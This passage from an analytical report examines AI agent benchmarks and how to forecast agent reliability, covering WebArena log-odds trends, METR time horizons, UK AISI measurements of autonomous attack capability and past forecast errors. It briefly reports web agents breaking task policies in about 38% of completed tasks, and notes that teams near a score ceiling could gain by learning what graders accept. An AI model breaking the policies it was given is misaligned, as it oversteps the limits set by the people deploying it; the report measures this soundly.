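where $C_t$ is 1 if the agent completes task $t$ and $V_t$ is the number of violations. Three open-source agents running on GPT-4o completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without a violation. About 38% of the completed tasks therefore broke at least one policy.

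Small risks add up over policies much as they do over steps. The tasks have about eight policies each. An agent with an independent 6% chance of breaking each one would keep all eight 61% of the time, close to the observed 62%. Levy and colleagues found that CuP fell from 18.2% on tasks with one policy to 7.1% on tasks with five or more. Tasks with many policies may also be harder in other ways, so the extra policies may not explain the whole drop.

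GPT-4o is several generations old, so current agents may complete far more of these tasks. They may also break fewer rules, but a higher completion rate alone wouldn't show that. CuP also weights every violation equally, whether the agent opened a forbidden page or deleted a customer's record.

Levy and colleagues also include pass^k, under the name all-pass@k, but they count a task as completed even if the agent broke a policy. A company that wants to leave an agent unattended would need to know the share of tasks that the agent completes in every attempt without ever breaking a policy.

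## Fitting a trend and forecasting from it

To estimate when agents will be dependable enough for a job, someone may extend a line through past scores. Between July 2023 and early 2026, the WebArena record rose from 14.4% to 74.3%, or about 23 points a year. A straight line at that rate reaches 95% in early 2027 and passes 100%, the highest possible score, a few months later.

Forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve instead. Suppose an agent solves every task below a certain difficulty, and most of a benchmark's tasks are of medium difficulty. If agents' ability rises steadily, the score climbs slowly while they can solve only the easy tasks, quickly through the middle, and slowly again when only the hardest tasks remain. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

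$$q(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}}, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad \ln\frac{q}{1-q}=a+bt .$$

The fraction $q/(1-q)$ is the odds of success, so an agent that completes 75% of tasks has odds of 3 to 1. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, has no upper or lower limit, so a straight line on that scale never predicts a score above 100%.

The curve depends on the tasks as well as the agents. If a benchmark has many easy tasks, many very hard ones and few in between, scores will stall halfway even while agents keep improving.

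### WebArena on the log-odds scale

The two ends of the WebArena series are

$$\ln\frac{0.144}{0.856}\approx -1.78 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{0.743}{0.257}\approx 1.06 .$$

The log-odds of success rose by 2.84 in about 2.6 years, or 1.1 a year, so the odds roughly tripled each year. At that rate, an agent that scores 50% would reach 75% a year later, but one that scores 90% would reach only 96%.

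A score of 95% has log-odds of 2.94, which is 1.88 above the log-odds of the early 2026 score. If the log-odds rise by 1.1 a year, the record would reach 95% in about 1.7 years, in late 2027.

This date comes from a line through two points, which fits perfectly whatever happened in between. The rise was uneven. The log-odds rose by about 1.36 a year up to the March 2025 record of 61.7%, but only 0.57 a year from then until May 2026, when NEC's system reached 75.7%. Measured by the share of failed tasks, progress slowed much less. The two measures disagree because, on a logistic curve, the share of failed tasks falls by a larger fraction each year. If the log-odds rise by 1.1 a year, that share falls by about two thirds a year as scores near 100%.

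| Assumption | WebArena record reaches 95% |
|---|---|
| Log-odds rise at their average rate since 2023 | Late 2027 |
| Log-odds rise at their rate since March 2025 | Mid-2029 |
| Failures fall by 3.2% a month, as since March 2025 | Mid-2030 |

There are no WebArena records above 76% that could tell us which of these curves is right.

### Grading errors and record scores

All three projections assume that a perfect agent would score 100%. If the grader rejects 7% of real successes, as one of the audits could imply, and never accepts a failure, then even a perfect agent scores 93%. The published score would never reach 95%. We can fit a curve with this lower ceiling,

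$$q(t)=\frac{0.93}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}},$$

and it puts the agent's real success rate at 95% in mid-2027, when the published score would be only 88%. False passes have the opposite effect, because they make the real success rate lower than the score suggests. The error rates may also have changed since 2023, which a curve with a fixed ceiling can't capture.

Using only record scores adds another bias. A record can't fall, and the score that sets it probably includes some luck. If ten equally good systems each took the test once, and each score had a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest score would be about 2.3 points above their true average. The real effect is smaller because all the systems face the same tasks, but it always raises the record.

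Record scores also depend on how much work teams put into a benchmark. The series lacks the strongest models of 2026, so the slower rise since 2025 may partly reflect teams losing interest in the benchmark. Extrapolating the record therefore also means predicting how many teams will keep tuning their systems for these particular websites.

### Forecasting the length of tasks

Forecasters can avoid the ceiling by measuring how long a task an agent can complete. METR defines an agent's time horizon, $T_{50}$, as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR estimates this by fitting a curve in which the log-odds of success fall by a constant amount each time the task length doubles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, so its log-odds fell by about 0.7 per doubling.

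METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In 2025, METR also compared horizons in domains beyond its usual tasks, including web navigation and desktop computer use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the exponential trends were similar across domains, but the absolute horizons differed. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

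Time horizons for computer use were among the shortest in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, people needed a median of about 112 seconds for an OSWorld task, and the best agents at the time completed a little over 40% of the tasks. Because these agents failed most of the tasks, their horizon was less than about two minutes, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on METR's tasks was already about an hour.

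We can make a rough conversion for WebArena too. People took 110 seconds on average. If every task took exactly that long, and the log-odds fell by 0.7 per doubling as they did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon would be

$$T_{50} = 110\text{ seconds}\times 2^{\,\text{log-odds}/0.7}.$$

This gives about 19 seconds for the 2023 baseline and about five minutes for the early 2026 record, with a doubling time of about eight months. That would be close to METR's seven months, but from a much lower starting point.

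The conversion depends heavily on the assumed curve. If agents instead fail at a constant rate per minute, as in Ord's original model, the same two scores give horizons of 39 seconds and 4.3 minutes, and the doubling time becomes almost a year. Testing which curve fits better would require web tasks of very different lengths, with measured human completion times for each. Even a perfect WebArena score would show only that agents can handle tasks that take people a few minutes.

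METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do a professional's eight-hour day. A closer comparison is the work of a new employee or outside contractor who doesn't know the background, and most jobs don't consist of separate, well-defined tasks. Time horizon estimates can also rest on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks.

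### Doubling times for attack tasks

UK AISI has made similar estimates for cybersecurity. Its tasks require an agent to find and exploit weaknesses, such as by reverse-engineering a program or attacking a website, so the results apply to attack rather than repair. More than a third of the task times come from timed attempts by experts, and the rest are experts' estimates.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter threshold than 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

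The difference between the two estimates grows quickly in a forecast. Over two years, the horizon would become eight times as long at the slower rate and about 34 times as long at the faster one.

Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of more than eight hours in every attempt. If Sonnet 4.5 had been exactly on the faster trend line, that trend would have put the horizon at about 45 minutes seven months later. AISI says it can't yet tell whether the two models are an exception or the start of a faster trend.

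AISI can no longer measure the best models' horizons precisely because its longest task takes 12 hours. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon at all. The longest tasks available therefore set a ceiling on task-length forecasts too.

Models still scored differently on AISI's longer simulations of attacks on company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack on one simulated network in six of ten attempts and on the other in three. GPT-5.5 completed the attack on the first network in three of ten attempts. Neither network had active defenders.

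Security repair seems to have no comparable series. To produce one, researchers would have to time people repairing flaws of widely varying difficulty and check the agents' patches as strictly as the people's.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

No forecast of a WebArena or security-repair score seems to have reached its target date yet. The closest evidence comes from Cybench, OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified, which tests ordinary software repairs.

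Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic forecasts, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They first fitted a straight line through the best models over time to predict Elo rating from release date, then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict benchmark score from Elo rating.

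They tried this and five other methods on past results from 38 models. At each stage, they fitted the curves to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones. The typical error was 9.5 points for the best models, compared with 12.5 points when they predicted scores directly from release dates. Some of these tests covered only two months, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts over a year or more.

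Pimpale and colleagues predicted a Cybench score of 55% in January 2026 with a simple scaffold and 66% with the best publicly known one. The best score at the end of 2025 was 82%, and Anthropic later regraded its own result for the leading model, raising it to 89%. Pimpale and colleagues' best guess for when scores would reach 90% was December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% in February 2026, though on 37 of the 40 tasks.

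They had warned that such an error was possible. Most of their data predated the spread of models that reason at length before answering, and few teams had yet tried to improve models' performance on Cybench. The forecast of 87% for SWE-bench Verified, where teams had built much better scaffolds, was too high.

In its yearly forecasting survey, the AI Digest collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the predictions with the outcomes. The median forecast for Cybench was 62%, which was 20 points too low. Epoch AI says this was likely because some respondents didn't extrapolate the existing trend and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores.

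They also had an outdated starting point. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, because the organisers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had expected the same rise in log-odds from 45%, their median forecast would have been about 71%, so the outdated score would account for nearly half of the error.

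The median OSWorld forecast, 60%, was also too low. The best score was 72.6%, which Epoch AI had first reported as 66.3%. But the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the respondents were predicting scores on a partly different test.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, erred in the other direction, predicting a score of 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025. The best score was 45.2% when *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* appeared. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 65% that November, so the 20-point miss amounted to a delay of only about five months. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

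The last column of the table gives each error on the log-odds scale. A minus sign means that the forecast was too low.

| Forecast | For | Predicted | Actual | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (Pimpale and colleagues) | January 2026 | 66% | 82% | −0.9 |
| Cybench (AI Digest survey) | End of 2025 | 62% | 82% | −1.0 |
| OSWorld (AI Digest survey) | End of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | −0.6 |
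| OSWorld (*AI 2027*) | Mid-2025 | 65% | 45.2% | +0.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (Pimpale and colleagues) | January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | +0.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (AI Digest survey) | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | +0.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (*AI 2027*) | Mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | +0.7 |

Whether a forecast was too high or too low depended more on the benchmark than on the forecaster. Both Cybench forecasts were too low, and all three for SWE-bench Verified were too high. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the same pattern among AI Futures Project's staff. Three of them did especially well on Cybench because they expected faster progress than most, and each had their worst result on another benchmark for the same reason.

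Respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Those who did so did fairly well, with 70% of the ranges for Cybench and 86% of those for OSWorld containing the actual result.

### How far to trust an extrapolation

The best argument for extrapolating is that people who ignored the trend on security tasks were less accurate than the trend. The median forecast for Cybench in the AI Digest survey was 20 points too low, even though half the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Within months, progress on attack tasks had also outpaced AISI's trend.

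Scores on newer, harder benchmarks have also risen quickly. The best CyberGym score rose from 22% to 83% in eight months, although the testers and scaffolds changed. On the log-odds scale, that rise is as large as WebArena's over 2.6 years. Stanford HAI reports that scores on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions for general assistants, rose from about 20% to 74.5% between January and September 2025.

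Scores have not risen this way on every benchmark. GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in 2024. In early 2026, the seven leading models in Stanford HAI's comparison scored between 63% and 70% on τ-bench, though possibly on a different mix of tasks.

The main argument against extrapolating is that a score measures ability less and less well as it approaches its ceiling. With a grader that wrongly rejects 7% of successes and accepts no failures, the share of recorded failures that are grading errors rises from about 22% for an agent that really completes 80% of tasks to more than half for one that completes 95%:

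$$\frac{0.07\times 0.95}{0.07\times 0.95+0.05}\approx 57\%.$$

At that stage, a team could raise its score more by learning what the grader accepts than by completing more tasks. False passes, by contrast, could let the score reach its ceiling before the ability does. In Le and colleagues' comparison of three Claude models on repair, scores rose by 0.97 in log-odds on the lenient check but by only 0.68 on the developers' tests.

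The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified show how hard it is to predict scores near the top of a benchmark's range. According to Epoch AI, some respondents expected the score to rise quickly towards 90%, as they had seen happen on other benchmarks. It ended the year at 80.9%. Of the benchmark's problems, 87% had been solved by at least one of the models Epoch AI had run.

A near-perfect score would also show only that a model can do the kinds of tasks in the benchmark. Epoch AI says that for OSWorld, it would mean a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on a Linux computer.

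Extrapolation is therefore most useful for predicting a score about a year ahead, while the score is still well below its ceiling. A projected date for reaching 95% or 99% is much less reliable, because the grader and faulty tasks affect scores most near the ceiling.

### A forecast for a particular job

To forecast reliability, we have to decide what would count as reliable before we look at any trend. This means fixing four things:

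1. The tasks, ideally a random sample of the work the agent will do, with some kept private.
2. The check that decides whether an attempt succeeded.
3. The scaffold, including its tools, hints and budget. The model inside it can change.
4. The required consistency, such as success in one attempt or in four out of four.

The next step is to measure today's agents under these conditions and choose a yearly rise from the most similar series. The forecast's range should be at least as wide as past errors. All seven forecasts in the table missed by between about 0.5 and 1.0 in log-odds, so 1.0 either way is a reasonable starting range for a one-year forecast. That range would have contained six of the seven outcomes and narrowly missed the seventh. But the seven forecasts cover only three benchmarks in one year, and some were for only a few months ahead.

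Suppose a company wants an agent to carry out tasks in its own web applications. The closest public test is WebArena-Pro, where the best agents score 62.3%, or 0.50 in log-odds. WebArena-Pro has no long series of scores, so we can estimate its trend from WebArena's. Log-odds on WebArena rose by 1.1 a year over the whole period and by 0.57 a year recently, so we can use a rate between the two, about 0.8 a year.

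For a repair example, suppose a maintainer wants an agent to find and fix flaws without being told where they are, and to succeed in all four attempts. GPT-6 Astra did this on 55.2% of CWE-bench tasks, or 0.21 in log-odds. The closest series with a strict check is Team Atlanta's manual review, in which the share of correct repairs rose from 52% to 71% in about a year. That is also a rise of about 0.8 in log-odds, though it compares one combination from 2025 with the best of ten from 2026.

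| | Web tasks | Security repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | WebArena-Pro's 300 test tasks | CWE-bench's 250 planted flaws |
| Check | The benchmark's own graders | Hidden attacks and functional tests |
| Scaffold | Claude Code or Codex | Codex, one hour per attempt |
| Required consistency | Average success rate | Success in all four attempts |
| Score in late 2026 | 62% | 55% |
| Central forecast for late 2027 | 79% | 73% |
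| Range for late 2027 | 62% to 91% | 55% to 88% |

The ranges start at today's scores because today's agents should still be available in a year; otherwise the lower ends would be 57% and 50%. The upper end is less certain for repair than for web tasks, because scores on CyberGym and SEC-bench both rose several times faster than 0.8 a year, although their checks are more lenient. The repair forecast also assumes that success in all four attempts improves as fast as average success, which has not yet been tested on any series.

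If the company needs success in all four attempts too, the web forecast is almost useless. For an average success rate $p$, the share of tasks that an agent completes four times in a row can be anywhere from $p^4$ to $p$. At today's average of 62.3%, this share is between 15% and 62%, and a year from now it could be anything up to 91%. Running each task four times would narrow this range far more than fitting a better curve would.

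Neither range reaches 95%, so a company that needs that level should plan to check the agent's work for at least the next year and then measure again. The company could also test the agent on 100 of its own tasks instead of the public ones. The score would have a standard error of up to five points, but it would measure performance on the work the company wants done.
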